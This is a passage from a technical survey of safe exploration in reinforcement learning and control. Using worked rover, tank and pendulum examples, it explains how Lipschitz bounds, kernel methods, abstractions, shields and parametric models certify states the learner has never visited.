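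E4's rule for switching to the escape policy resembles SOOPER's. E4 adds the cost so far to the worst-case cost of escaping after one more action, and turns back when the sum comes within one step's maximum cost of the budget for unknown states. Suppose that budget is 10, each step costs at most 1, and the way back never takes more than four steps. If we ignore discounting, E4 explores for five steps and then returns, for a total cost of at most nine. Before exploring again, it has to spend a fixed period in known states at low cost, which requires something like the rover's "stay".

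E4 assumes that every step in an unknown state has the maximum cost, so it does not need labels for those states. For the dynamics, it uses an uncertainty set for each state-action pair, containing all the transition probabilities not yet ruled out. The escape policy must stay within the budget even under the worst of them. If there are U unknown states and A actions, and each set has a probability of at most η of excluding the true transition probabilities, the expected cost stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − (U·A·η + δ). With 91 unknown states, five actions and η = 0.01%, the sets alone contribute up to about 4.6% to the failure probability.

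Data cannot provide these sets at the beginning. In a world with 100 states and five actions, a standard set based on counting outcomes rules out nothing until the learner has tried an action about 40 times in the same state. Until then, narrower sets have to come from prior knowledge. In a worked example on a 10-by-10 grid, the agent starts with nine known cells along the south wall. An expert supplies models of how each action behaves in the open and at the walls, a 10% upper limit on how often actions fail, and a minimum distance between opposite walls.

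Making a state known also takes many visits. With 100 states, five actions, a discount factor of 0.98, costs and rewards of at most 1 per step, a tolerated error of 1 and 95% confidence, the worst-case formula requires about 2 × 10²⁹ visits to a single state. Practical versions could use far fewer visits, but the formula would then no longer guarantee their estimates.

SOOPER avoids places where the learner has no reliable way out, so it may miss the best policy. E4 assumes that there are no such places. Even under the worst dynamics in its uncertainty sets, some policy must lead back from every unknown state before the budget runs out. This assumption suits harm that builds up gradually, such as wear from repeatedly bumping into walls. For the original rover, however, the uncertainty set for "east" must exclude the permanent pit, because no escape policy can meet the budget if the pit remains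 possible.

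## How Lipschitz and kernel bounds certify unvisited states

No fallback or escape policy gets the original rover into cell 1, but a smoothness assumption can rule out the pit itself. If the ground changes only gradually, firm ground under the wheels means the ground a short distance ahead is also firm.

### A safe radius around each measurement

Suppose the rover carries a probe that measures the firmness of the ground beneath it. Let r(s) be the true firmness at place s, and call s safe if r(s) is at least h. The probe's reading m has an error of at most e. The designers also know a Lipschitz constant L, which means the firmness at any two places s and s′ differs by at most L times the distance d(s, s′) between them.

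The true firmness at s is then at least m − e, so the firmness at s′ is at least m − e − L · d(s, s′). A place s′ that the rover has never visited is therefore safe if

m − e − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

If the safety reading at one place is m, with an error of at most e, then every place within a distance of (m − e − h)/L is certified safe, where h is the safety threshold and L is the Lipschitz constant. For example, with m = 1.0, e = 0.1, h = 0 and L = 2 per metre, the radius is 0.45 m.

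If the cells are 0.5 m apart, the rover cannot certify any new cells, because the next one lies just outside the radius. If they are 0.25 m apart, the next cell has a firmness of at least 0.4, but the one after that could be as low as −0.1. The rover can therefore drive to the next cell, measure again, and continue for as long as its readings are at least 0.6. With cells 0.5 m apart, it would need readings of at least 1.1.

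The probe, like the seismometer, can distinguish the two planets before the rover drives east. If the next cell, 0.25 m away, contained a pit with a firmness below 0, the probe would read less than 0.6.

The certificate is valid only if L is large enough. If firmness can really change by 4 per metre, it could fall from 0.9 to −0.1 within 0.25 m, and a rover that assumes L = 2 would certify the pit as safe and drive into it. Assuming L = 4 when 2 would do is safe, but it shrinks the radius to 0.225 m, so the rover never leaves its cell.

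A Lipschitz bound also can't certify any state until the rover has taken a measurement somewhere, so the rover still needs a starting state already known to be safe.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a kernel bound

Sensor readings contain random noise, so a rover should be able to combine many of them. Most work on this kind of exploration therefore uses a kernel, a function k(s, s′) that describes how closely the values at places s and s′ are linked. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the places and ℓ is a length scale. Every kernel has a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. These methods assume that the norm of r is at most a known number B.

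This implies a Lipschitz bound, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out. The values at s and s′ differ by at most B times

√( k(s, s) − 2k(s, s′) + k(s′, s′) ).

With a kernel length scale of ℓ = 1 m and a norm bound of B = 2, the function's values at places 0.25 m apart can differ by at most 0.50, almost the same limit as with a Lipschitz constant of L = 2 per metre.

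A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. After each reading, it gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for every place. Suppose the rover takes one reading of 1.0, with a noise of 0.1. Before the reading, the process predicts 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. Afterwards it gives the following figures, where the lower limit is two standard deviations below the prediction.

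| Distance from the reading | Predicted firmness | Standard deviation | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 m | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 m | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 1 m | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 |

With a threshold of 0, the rover can again move 0.25 m but not 0.5 m. The two methods differ when the rover has two readings. Suppose it has measured 1.0 at two places 1 m apart, which it reached by a detour. The Lipschitz certificate does not cover the point halfway between them, since each reading gives a lower bound of only −0.1 there. The Gaussian process predicts 1.09 at that point with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the lower limit is 0.71 and the rover can cross.

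Two standard deviations are only an illustration. The safety proofs use a multiplier calculated from B, the noise and the number of readings, so that the limits hold at all places and times with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the noise in the readings, since the true firmness is a fixed function. The guarantee holds for every function whose norm is within the bound, so it is a worst-case guarantee over a model class, even though the calculation looks Bayesian.

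### A rover that knows where each action leads

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adds the problem of getting around. It starts from a seed of safe states, any two of which a path inside the seed must connect. A single state with a "stay" action is enough. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It takes the lower limit on r at every state it already accepts and uses the Lipschitz bound to certify states nearby.
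2. From these, it keeps the states that it can reach in one move from an accepted state.
3. It drops any state that has no path back to the accepted states through certified ones. The remaining states join the accepted set.
4. It looks for "expanders", accepted states where a sufficiently good reading would certify at least one new state. It drives to the expander with the widest interval by the shortest safe path and takes a reading.

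It stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen tolerance ε.

The theorem assumes the norm bound, the Lipschitz constant and the seed. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the learner visits is safe. After a finite number of readings, the accepted set also contains every state that a learner could certify, step by step, from readings accurate to within ε. The bound on the number of readings grows with the number of states, and halving ε at least quadruples it.

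SafeMDP assumes that the rover's transitions are known, so when it chooses "east", only the safety of the move is uncertain, not which cell it will enter. This assumption fits the original rover's problem if the next cell is either firm or a pit, but if "east" might move the rover three cells forward or turn it north, the algorithm could check the wrong cell.

The test used height data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the safety limit at 25 degrees. The safety value of a move was the height difference between its two squares, so a climb of more than about 47 cm counted as unsafe. Driving downhill never broke this rule, so only the return condition could keep the rover out of a crater it could enter but not leave.

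SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version that kept the return condition but ignored the slope limit relied on known transitions that treat Mars as flat, and it eventually attempted an unsafe move at the crater's edge. A version that did not look for expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

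The theorem does not cover this experiment. The researchers used a multiplier of √2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. At round 525 with δ = 5%, the theorem's formula would require nearly 500, even on favourable assumptions about the kernel. They chose the smaller value because the theorem's value makes the rover very cautious. They also used the Gaussian process limits directly, and the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. They had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. So the experiment is evidence that the method can work with much narrower intervals on one patch of terrain, but it does not test the guarantee.

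### What "complete" exploration leaves out

SafeMDP's exploration is complete only relative to what the Lipschitz bound can certify, which may be much less than what is safe. On a plain with a firmness of 0.9 everywhere, cells 0.5 m apart and L = 2 per metre, even an exact reading certifies only the ground within 0.45 m, which doesn't reach the next cell. The rover therefore never leaves its seed, and this still meets the theorem's definition of complete exploration.

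A rover that can stop anywhere avoids this problem but may still not reach all the safe ground. Suppose firmness falls steadily from 1.0 at the rover's starting point to 0 at the edge of a pit one metre away. With exact readings and L = 2, the rover can advance 0.5 m, then 0.25 m, then 0.125 m, and get as close to the edge as it likes. If it has to allow for an error of 0.1 but its readings happen to be exact, it never gets closer than 0.1 m. With L = 10, each step covers only a tenth of the remaining distance instead of half.

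The rover cannot reach some safe ground, however accurate its readings are. For example, it cannot cross a ring of soft ground to reach the firm plateau inside.

A task may not require exploring everything that the assumptions can certify. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause let an ordinary learner, which ignores safety, propose where to go. Their algorithm, GoOSE, allows the proposal if it has a certificate. Otherwise, GoOSE takes readings in the safe region until it can either certify the proposal or establish that readings of the chosen accuracy will never certify it. In the second case, the learner has to propose something else. GoOSE also applies the Lipschitz bound repeatedly before taking another reading. In a chain of 100 cells where the existing limits for each cell certify the next one, GoOSE accepts them all in one round, while SafeMDP needs 99.

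### When the learner does not know where its actions lead

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* applies the Lipschitz argument to the transitions. Each action has a single outcome in each state, which the learner observes without noise but does not know beforehand. The learner knows two constants, Lₛ and Lₐ. The same action taken in two states a distance d apart leads to outcomes at most Lₛ · d apart. Two actions a distance d apart, taken in the same state, lead to outcomes at most Lₐ · d apart.

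Suppose the learner has seen action a′ lead from s′ to s″. Action a in state s must then lead to a state within

Lₛ · d(s, s′) + Lₐ · d(a, a′)

of s″. Each observed transition gives a range of this kind, and the true outcome lies in all of them. An untried action has a certificate if the learner already knows a way back to its seed from every state that lies in all the ranges.

In one of the test environments, a simulated robot jumps along a line. It can choose jumps of up to 12 units in either direction, but mud shortens them. The ground is dry within 3 units of the centre and gets muddier further out, until at a distance of 9 the robot can no longer move. Here Lₛ is 3, so moving the starting point by 0.2 shifts the landing point by at most 0.6. A full jump back towards the centre from 8.6 lands at 7.8, so the same jump from 8.8 must land between 7.2 and 8.4. If the robot knows the way home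 from all those positions, it can safely enter 8.8. Once there, it finds that the jump lands at 8.4. From 9.0, the jump could therefore land anywhere between 7.8 and 9.0. The robot might not move at all, so it doesn't go there, and in this case it would indeed have been stuck.

The guarantee is deterministic. If the two constants are at least as large as the true ones, the learner can always return to its seed. The learner needs no list of unsafe states, because safety here means being able to return, much as it does for Moldovan and Abbeel.

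Exploration in this scheme is slow. In a second environment, where the robot jumps on a hill, no method reached the whole safe region within 600 actions, partly because the researchers considered only 139 positions. More positions would have let the learner go further but required much more computation. Both environments are one-dimensional, but with 100 values per dimension, a six-dimensional system has a trillion states. The number of states on the edge of the safe region also grows exponentially with the dimension, and the researchers note that their algorithm has to explore this edge because it does not extrapolate from its data. The hill also becomes steeper without limit, so no Lipschitz constant holds everywhere, and the researchers used one that holds near the centre.

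### Practising on a low wire

Two situations can be alike without being close together. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter give the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet above the ground to prepare for a walk between two skyscrapers.

Their learner faces unknown transitions that are also random. For any two state-action pairs, the designers supply an analogy, which matches the possible outcomes of one pair with those of the other, and a number Δ that limits how much the probabilities differ:

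Σ_{s′} | P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã) | ≤ Δ.

Here α(s′) is the outcome of the second pair that corresponds to s′. For example, a fall onto the grass below the low wire corresponds to a fall into the street.

An analogy alone cannot rule out a fall from the high wire. Even if the walker never falls from the low wire, the chance of falling from the high one could be as large as Δ. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows a number τ such that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ. Suppose τ is 10% and Δ is 2.5%. If a fall from the high wire were possible, its probability would be at least 10% there and so at least 7.5% on the low wire. The chance of taking 60 steps on the low wire without falling would then be below 1%, so 60 successful steps rule out a fall from the high wire with 99% confidence.

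The learner also needs a safe seed in which it can move freely, and it must know which state-action pairs are immediately dangerous. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then never takes a dangerous action. The algorithm also limits the number of steps on which the learner does noticeably worse than the best policy that keeps to states with a safe return, but this guarantee needs a stronger assumption. Whenever the learner could safely add a pair at the edge of its safe region, there must be a way back on which every step resembles a pair inside the region, with Δ at most τ/4. Roderick and colleagues admit that this may seem stringent. Without it, the learner would still be safe, but it might stop expanding its region and perform poorly forever.

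They tested the method on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and on a platform game in which a bad jump leads to a fall. In the game, two situations counted as analogous if they had the same surface (sand, ice or concrete) and differed only in horizontal position. The algorithm reached no unsafe states in either environment. R-max, given the same analogies, reached an average of 5,016 unsafe states on the grid and 542 in the game. Analogies speed up learning, but they keep a learner safe only if it refuses actions that the analogies have not yet certified.

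### Cars, drones and pendulums

Cars and drones move through continuous states and cannot jump from one measurement point to the next. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) studies such systems when the dynamics are known and only the safety constraint is unknown, as in SafeMDP. The paper assumes a bound on the constraint's kernel norm and a safe set in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. The learner looks for a state that it can safely reach, from which it can safely return within a fixed time, and where its interval for the constraint is at least ε wide. It goes there, takes a measurement and returns.

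Each such measurement reduces the uncertainty by at least a fixed amount, so the learner runs out of places to measure after a finite number of trips. This number does not depend on how finely the space is divided into cells. With high probability, the system stays safe throughout, and the learner finishes having explored everything it could safely reach and return from, up to the accuracy ε.

Complete exploration requires the further assumption that the system can get arbitrarily close to the edge of the region it knows to be safe. Prajapat and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that can only turn anticlockwise and has an obstacle ahead of it at an unknown position. To locate the obstacle, the pendulum would have to approach the edge of its safe region, but it couldn't turn back if it then detected the obstacle. It has to stay further away, so it avoids some harmless positions. Cars,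 wheeled robots and drones usually do not have this problem.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), the learner instead knows the constraints, including which states are unsafe, but not the dynamics. The next state is f(x, u) plus bounded noise, where x is the current state, u the control and f an unknown function. The learner knows bounds on the kernel norm of each component of f. It also starts in a safe set. A known controller can keep it there under every f that its assumptions allow, and it can move from any state in the set to any other.

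The learner uses its data to build the set of all dynamics models that remain possible. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set under every model in this set. The plan must also pass through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain under at least one of these models. If the system follows the predicted path, the learner collects data at that state. If the system departs from the path by more than a calculated amount, it must already have passed through an uncertain state, so the learner gains information in either case.

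With probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies the constraints at all times and exploration ends after a finite number of plans. Unlike SOOPER, the algorithm needs no resets. If the learner also has an accurate enough model of the dynamics inside the safe set, a second version finds a nearly optimal policy without exploring everything.

Long plans are hard to certify because errors grow. If f has a Lipschitz constant L, and model error and noise together come to at most c per step, the real path can differ from the predicted one after n steps by up to

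c · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With c = 1 cm and L = 1.2, this is 26 cm after ten steps and 1.87 m after twenty. A drone that has to allow for 1.87 m cannot plan to fly through a narrow gate, even if it would get through.

The learner can also miss safe policies that it cannot reach gradually from those it can already certify. Suppose a car can safely stop in front of a ditch or jump across it at high speed, but falls in at any speed in between. A learner that starts with stopping and expands its policies gradually would have to try the speeds at which the car falls in, so it may never discover that the car can jump. The guarantee of complete exploration therefore covers only policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous path of safe policies.

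### An exact limit on what feedback can control

If a system is uncertain enough, no learner can even keep it from running away. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, find the exact point at which this happens for systems of the form

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁.

Here y is the output, u is the control and w is bounded noise. The function f is unknown, but apart from jumps of limited size, it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Under a feedback law, each control can be any function of all the outputs so far, so the law can include any form of learning.

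If L is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.914), some feedback law keeps the output bounded for every f in the class. If L is at or above this value, then for every feedback law and every starting output, the class contains an f for which the output eventually exceeds every bound.

The number comes from a race between learning and error. Xie and Guo's feedback law estimates f(yₜ) from the most similar past output. Unless the two are already very close, it then aims for the middle of the range that the outputs have covered so far. Ignoring noise and jumps, the estimate can be wrong by L times the distance to that past output. Let Wₜ be the width of the range at step t. If the latest output has just widened the range from Wₜ₋₁ to Wₜ, it lies Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁ away from the nearest earlier output. The next output can therefore miss the middle by L · (Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁), and the edge of the range is only Wₜ/2 from the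 middle. In the worst case, the new width is

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + L · (Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁) − Wₜ/2 = (L + ½) · Wₜ − L · Wₜ₋₁.

With L = 3 and initial widths of 1 and 2, the next widths are 4, 8 and 16, and the range keeps doubling. With L = 2, the next widths are 3 and 3.5, and then the formula gives 2.75. Since the range cannot shrink, the next output must fall inside it, and the growth stops. The threshold between stopping and continued growth is L = 3/2 + √2, the larger solution of (L + ½)² = 4L. Xie and Guo prove that no feedback law can raise this threshold.

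More prior knowledge raises the threshold. Xie and Guo show this for functions with a known symmetry, where each observation also reveals the value of f at a second point. The threshold is lower when a system's next output depends on several past outputs. Zhang and Guo extend the negative result to such systems in *A limit to the capability of feedback*, and their inequality implies that with two past outputs, no feedback law works once L reaches about 1.80.

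How often the controller observes the system matters too. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* describes a continuously moving system that the controller observes every H seconds. L limits how fast the unknown part of the motion grows with distance from zero. No controller works if L · H is above 7.53, and one exists if L · H is below about 1.39. With L = 10 per second, some controller works if it observes the system every tenth of a second, but none works with only one observation per second.

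### Bounded outputs and fixed safety limits

Stability in Xie and Guo's theorem means only that the output stays below some finite bound, which may depend on f and the starting output and may be unknown beforehand. A safety constraint, by contrast, sets the limit in advance.

Suppose f is 1,000 everywhere. If the first control is 0, the next output is about 1,000. The learner can then estimate f to within the noise, and a control of −1,000 keeps the output near zero from then on. The system is stable, but it has already broken a safety limit of 10. The class contains constant functions of every size, so for any first control, some of them push the output past the limit. No learner can therefore guarantee that the output stays within a fixed limit for every function in this class, even with L = 0.

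A safe seed lets the controller keep the output bounded however large L is. Suppose the designers know f exactly for outputs between −10 and 10, the noise never exceeds 1 in magnitude, and the system starts in that interval. The control u = −f(y) then makes each new output equal to the noise, so every later output stays between −1 and 1. L limits only how far the learner can safely explore outside the interval. If f has no jumps and L is 3, the learner can let the output rise to 13 and still be sure of returning it to the interval in one step, because the error in its estimate of f plus the noise is at most 3 · 3 + 1 = 10. If L is 9, it can let the output rise only to 11.

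## How coarse abstractions and parametric models certify unvisited states

Smoothness assumptions limit how much a system can change over a short distance. Engineers often know cruder facts about a whole system, such as the most water a pipe can carry. Sometimes they know its governing equation except for a few numbers. A learner can also use this knowledge to certify states it has never visited.

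### A tank that must not overflow or run dry

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank as their main example. The tank holds 100 litres, and the learner controls only the inflow valve, which lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. The outflow varies between 0 and 1 litre per second. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner tries to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so the learner has to try different levels.

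The level, measured in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. After closing the valve, the learner cannot reopen it for three seconds. The outflow may remove 3 litres in that time, so the level must be at least 4 when the valve closes. Opening the valve may add 6 litres in three seconds if nothing flows out, so the level must be at most 93 when the valve opens. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute enforces these two limits.

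After the three seconds, the learner can always stop the level from rising by closing the valve, or from falling by opening it, because an open valve lets in at least as much water as flows out. The learner therefore has to open the valve when the level is down to 1 and close it when the level is above 97.

All of this follows from the bounds on the flow, so the learner can rely on it from the first second, even though it knows nothing about the heater and the tank may never have held 4 or 93 litres.

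### Why a coarse model can guarantee safety

The tank model is an abstraction, a simpler model that groups real states. Let f(s) be the group that contains the real state s. For each group z and action a, the abstraction has a set N(z, a) of groups in which the system might be one step later. It also marks some groups as unsafe. Such an abstraction is sound for safety if it meets two conditions:

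- If action a can take the real system from s to s′, then N(f(s), a) contains f(s′).
- If s is unsafe, the abstraction marks f(s) as unsafe.

In the safety game, the learner in group z picks an action a, and an opponent then picks any group in N(z, a). A computer solves the game by starting with all the unmarked groups and applying the same repeated deletion as for a finite class of environments. The groups that remain form the winning region W. In each group z in W, the learner has at least one action a for which N(z, a) lies inside W.

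If the real system starts in a state whose group is in W, and the learner takes only actions of this kind, the system never enters an unsafe state. The proof is by induction. Suppose the group of the current state s is in W. Then the chosen action a has all of N(f(s), a) inside W. By the first condition, the group of the next real state s′ is in N(f(s), a), and therefore in W. W contains no marked groups, so by the second condition s′ is safe. If the abstraction omits a move that the real system can make, the proof fails at that move.

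In the tank example, each group specifies the water level, the valve setting and how long the valve has had that setting. The resulting game has 602 states. The real tank has many more, since its state also includes the water temperature and the exact level.

An abstraction could also help the rover. Suppose its designers have a map that correctly labels every cell as rock, dust or pit. They know that "stay" always works and that one move from rock never ends in a pit, but a move from dust may end anywhere. Rock and dust both belong to the winning region. The shield lets the rover drive from any rock cell, including those no rover has visited, and blocks driving from dust. If cell 0 is rock, the rover may drive east, because the designers' knowledge rules out Pit.

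### How loose the bounds can be

A sound abstraction stays sound when it is made coarser, but it can become less permissive. Suppose two abstractions have the same groups and markings, and the second allows every move the first does, plus some others. An action guaranteed to stay inside a set of groups in the second is also guaranteed to stay inside it in the first, because the first allows fewer moves. The extra moves can therefore remove states from the winning region and actions from the permitted list, but never add any.

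The table applies this to the tank. The first row uses the bounds from the original example, and the other rows show what happens if the engineers know less about the same tank.

| Inflow when open (litres/s) | Outflow (litres/s) | Level at which the learner may open the valve | Level at which the learner may close the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 93 or below | 4 or above |
| 1 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 69 or below | 4 or above |
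| 1 to 32 | 0 to 1 | 3 or below | 4 or above |
| 1 to 33 | 0 to 1 | No winning strategy | No winning strategy |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | No winning strategy | No winning strategy |

With an upper limit of 32 litres per second, the learner has to let the tank run almost dry before it opens the valve, but it can still operate the tank safely forever. With a limit of 33, three seconds of inflow could add 99 litres and overflow a tank holding only 1 litre. The learner can therefore never open the valve, and the tank may run dry if the valve stays closed.

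In the last row, the level may fall by 1 litre per second even with the valve open. A tank with 50 litres could be empty after 50 seconds whatever the learner does. The real outflow may never exceed 1 litre per second, but a learner given only the looser bound cannot guarantee safety from any starting level.

The grouping can also be too coarse. The rover's shield blocks driving from every dust cell, although most may be far from any pit. If the designers split "dust" into "dust next to a pit" and "other dust", the rover could drive from the other dust cells.

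### Which moves are possible, and how likely they are

The proof depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the tank in which an open valve adds 1 or 2 litres with equal probability, and the outflow is 0 or 1 litre with equal probability. If the inflow were 2 litres only once in a million seconds, the shield that guarantees safety would be the same.

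Knowing the transition probabilities would not let such a shield allow more actions either, if there are finitely many states and actions and the model lists every possible transition individually and no impossible ones. Sure and almost-sure safety are then equivalent, so a learner that must guarantee safety needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are.

This changes when the designers tolerate some risk. Suppose the learner is about to open the valve when the tank holds 94 litres. The tank overflows only if 2 litres flow in and nothing flows out in each of the next three seconds. In the version by Waga and colleagues, this has a probability of (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. Designers who tolerate a 2% risk could allow the action, but only if they know these probabilities or an upper limit on them.

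In a simulator, this information is easy to get. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates a probabilistic model from a simulated grid world and computes a shield from it once, before training begins. The user sets a threshold for risks such as falling into lava from a slippery cliff in one test world. But a rover on an unexplored planet has no simulator that already contains the dynamics.

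### A shield that learns its model from accidents

Waga and colleagues designed a dynamic shield for systems that have no existing model. The shield builds a model while the learner trains and regularly recomputes which actions it permits.

The method stores all runs so far as a tree in which each path is a sequence of moves and their observed results. An algorithm called RPNI then merges points in the tree that seem to represent the same situation. The original RPNI merges two points unless a record contradicts the merge. Early in training there are few records, so it merges too many points, and the shield then blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the same long sequence of moves and results has followed both.

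After an accident in one situation, merging lets the shield block the same action in a similar one. For example, if a car has hit a wall after turning left, the shield may forbid that turn at another point that the model treats as equivalent. This transfer depends on the algorithm's guess that the two situations are alike.

Waga and colleagues' shield treats every untried action as safe. The usual algorithm would block all such actions, because the learned model contains no safe outcome for them, and this would prevent the exploration that the learner needs. A dynamic shield would therefore let the original rover drive east on both planets. On Pit, it would block the action afterwards, which helps only if someone can put the rover back in cell 0.

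Waga and colleagues prove that the shield guarantees safety, whatever the transition probabilities are, if the learned model abstracts the real system. This means that the model must contain every sequence of moves that the real system can produce, with the same results. They argue that the learned model meets this condition in the limit, provided that the learner eventually tries every action the shield permits and that episodes are long enough to reach every state. The theorem does not guarantee safety before then. The method also assumes that the system is deterministic once the learner's and the environment's moves are fixed.

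The experiments fit this description. Averaged over 30 runs, the dynamic shield led to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than an unshielded learner or an earlier model-free shielding method in all seven test environments. In a racing game, episodes in which the car spun off the road fell by about 77%. In a small grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, episodes with collisions fell only from 6,996 to 5,623.

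The final policies were often better as well. In a simulated taxi task, the shielded learner finished every test episode without damage, while the unshielded learner did so in 57% of them. In the grid world, however, the share of safe test episodes fell from 80% to 73% with the shield, probably because it also blocked some useful exploration. The method can prevent many repeated accidents, but the paper claims only that it reduces undesired behaviour during learning.

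### One unknown number

Engineers who know the form of an equation can get much stronger transfer than merging provides. Suppose a system follows

x′ = a·x + u,

where x is the position, u is the control and a is an unknown number somewhere in an interval of width w. The next position x′ must lie between −1 and 1.

As a varies over its interval, a·x covers a range of length |x|·w. The control shifts this range but cannot shorten it. The safe region has length 2, so a control that is safe for every a in the interval exists exactly when

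|x|·w ≤ 2.

At x = 0.8, a control can be guaranteed safe only if the range of possible values for a is at most 2.5 wide. If a lies between 0 and 2.5, then a·x lies between 0 and 2, and the only safe control is u = −1. If a lies between 0 and 3, then a·x lies between 0 and 2.4, and every control breaks the constraint for some value of a.

The control u = 0 is always safe at x = 0, so the difficulty begins at the first non-zero position, which the learner can choose if there is no noise. A control of 0.01 moves it from 0 to exactly 0.01, where it can find a safe control as long as the interval of possible values of a is at most 200 wide. After applying that control, it can compute a = (x′ − u)/x from the next position x′. This single observation at 0.01 is enough to determine which controls are safe at 0.8 or anywhere else.

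The only requirement is a finite interval whose ends the learner knows. If a can be any real number, every non-zero position is too far from the start, so the learner has to stay at 0 forever, like the rover in cell 0.

### Many unknown numbers

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for systems with n coordinates. The next state is A·x, where x is the current state and A is an unknown n × n matrix. The designers know a set of matrices, defined by linear inequalities, that contains A. In each experiment, they choose a starting state in a safe region and observe the next state, which must also lie in that region for every matrix in the set that fits the data so far.

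One of their examples has two coordinates:

x₁′ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ and x₂′ = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂.

The designers know that a₁₁ and a₂₂ lie between 1 and 2, and that a₁₂ and a₂₁ lie between 0 and 1. Each coordinate must stay between 1 and 3. At first only the starting point (1, 1) has a certificate, because from any other point in the region at least one coordinate could exceed 3. From (2, 1), for instance, x₁′ could be as large as 5.

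Suppose the system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). Since a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, a₁₁ must be 1 and a₁₂ must be 0. The designers also know that a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 2, but not the two values separately. This is enough to certify (2, 1), because from there x₁′ must be 2 and x₂′ = 2 + a₂₁ lies between 2 and 3. When they start the system at (2, 1), it moves to (2, 3), so a₂₁ and a₂₂ are both 1, and the designers know the whole system after two safe experiments. A plan fixed in advance could not have done this, since it could use only the point (1, 1).

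With slightly weaker prior knowledge, the designers could not have certified even a first experiment as safe. If a₁₁ might be as large as 2.1, then x₁′ could be at least 3.1 wherever in the region the system started.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, after at most n experiments, their algorithm either identifies the true table or shows that no safe sequence of experiments can identify it. The algorithm needs only linear programming, a standard and efficient type of calculation.

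The designers need only n experiments because the system is linear. If they know where states x and y lead, they also know where any linear combination of them leads, because A·(px + qy) = p·Ax + q·Ay. Experiments from n linearly independent starting states therefore determine A.

The designers can stop experimenting once every starting point with a certificate is a combination of points already tried. The same fact then lets them predict the result of any further safe experiment, so more experiments would rule out no tables and certify no new points.

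The designers can also use longer runs. A two-step run gives two observations, so under mild conditions half as many runs are enough. But the system must stay safe for both steps, so fewer starting points have certificates. If safe learning is impossible with one-step runs, it is impossible with longer runs too.

The framework assumes that someone can start the system in any certified state. It also does not guarantee safety after the observed steps, so a one-step run may leave the system in a state from which the designers have to rescue it. The result about n experiments requires exact measurements, but Ahmadi and colleagues can still compute which starting points are safe when disturbances and measurement errors are bounded.

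### When noise pushes the system off its starting point

Noise makes it harder for the learner to rely on starting near zero. Suppose that x′ = a·x + u plus a random disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5, and that the safety constraint applies to the expected next position, a·x + u. The actual position may be as far as 1.5 from zero. If the interval for a has a width of at most 2/1.5, or about 1.33, the learner can stay safe forever even if it never learns anything. With a wider interval, its safety may depend on whether it learns enough about a before the noise carries it too far out.

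Schiffer and Janson study a system in which a second unknown number, b, multiplies the control. Besides the intervals for a and b, they assume that the learner has an initial controller, a known rule for choosing u from x. This controller must keep the expected position within its limits, with a small margin, from every position that the noise is at all likely to produce.

The learner starts with the initial controller, which is safe. It adds small random variations to the controls, which the margin makes safe, and estimates a and b from the results. These estimates transfer to unvisited positions because the equation has the same a and b everywhere. Apart from the margin, which shrinks as the run gets longer, Schiffer and Janson regard their assumption as equivalent to being able to identify at least one safe controller. They write that safe learning is clearly impossible without one.

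They remark that many earlier papers had developed algorithms with guaranteed safety, but that to their knowledge nobody had quantified exactly how much prior information is necessary. For bounded noise they give an amount that is sufficient. If the expected position must stay between −D and D, the noise is at most W and the run lasts T steps, a safe initial controller exists whenever neither interval is wider than

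(D − b_max/log T) / ((1 + a_max/b_min) · (D + W)).

With D = 1, W = 0.5 and a million steps, the formula covers a learner that knows only that a is between 0.7 and 1.0 and b is between 1.0 and 1.3. The formula is conservative, since the earlier calculation allowed an interval of width 1.33 for a when the effect of the control was known. Exactly how much information is enough in this setting remains an open question.

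### What safety costs in the long run

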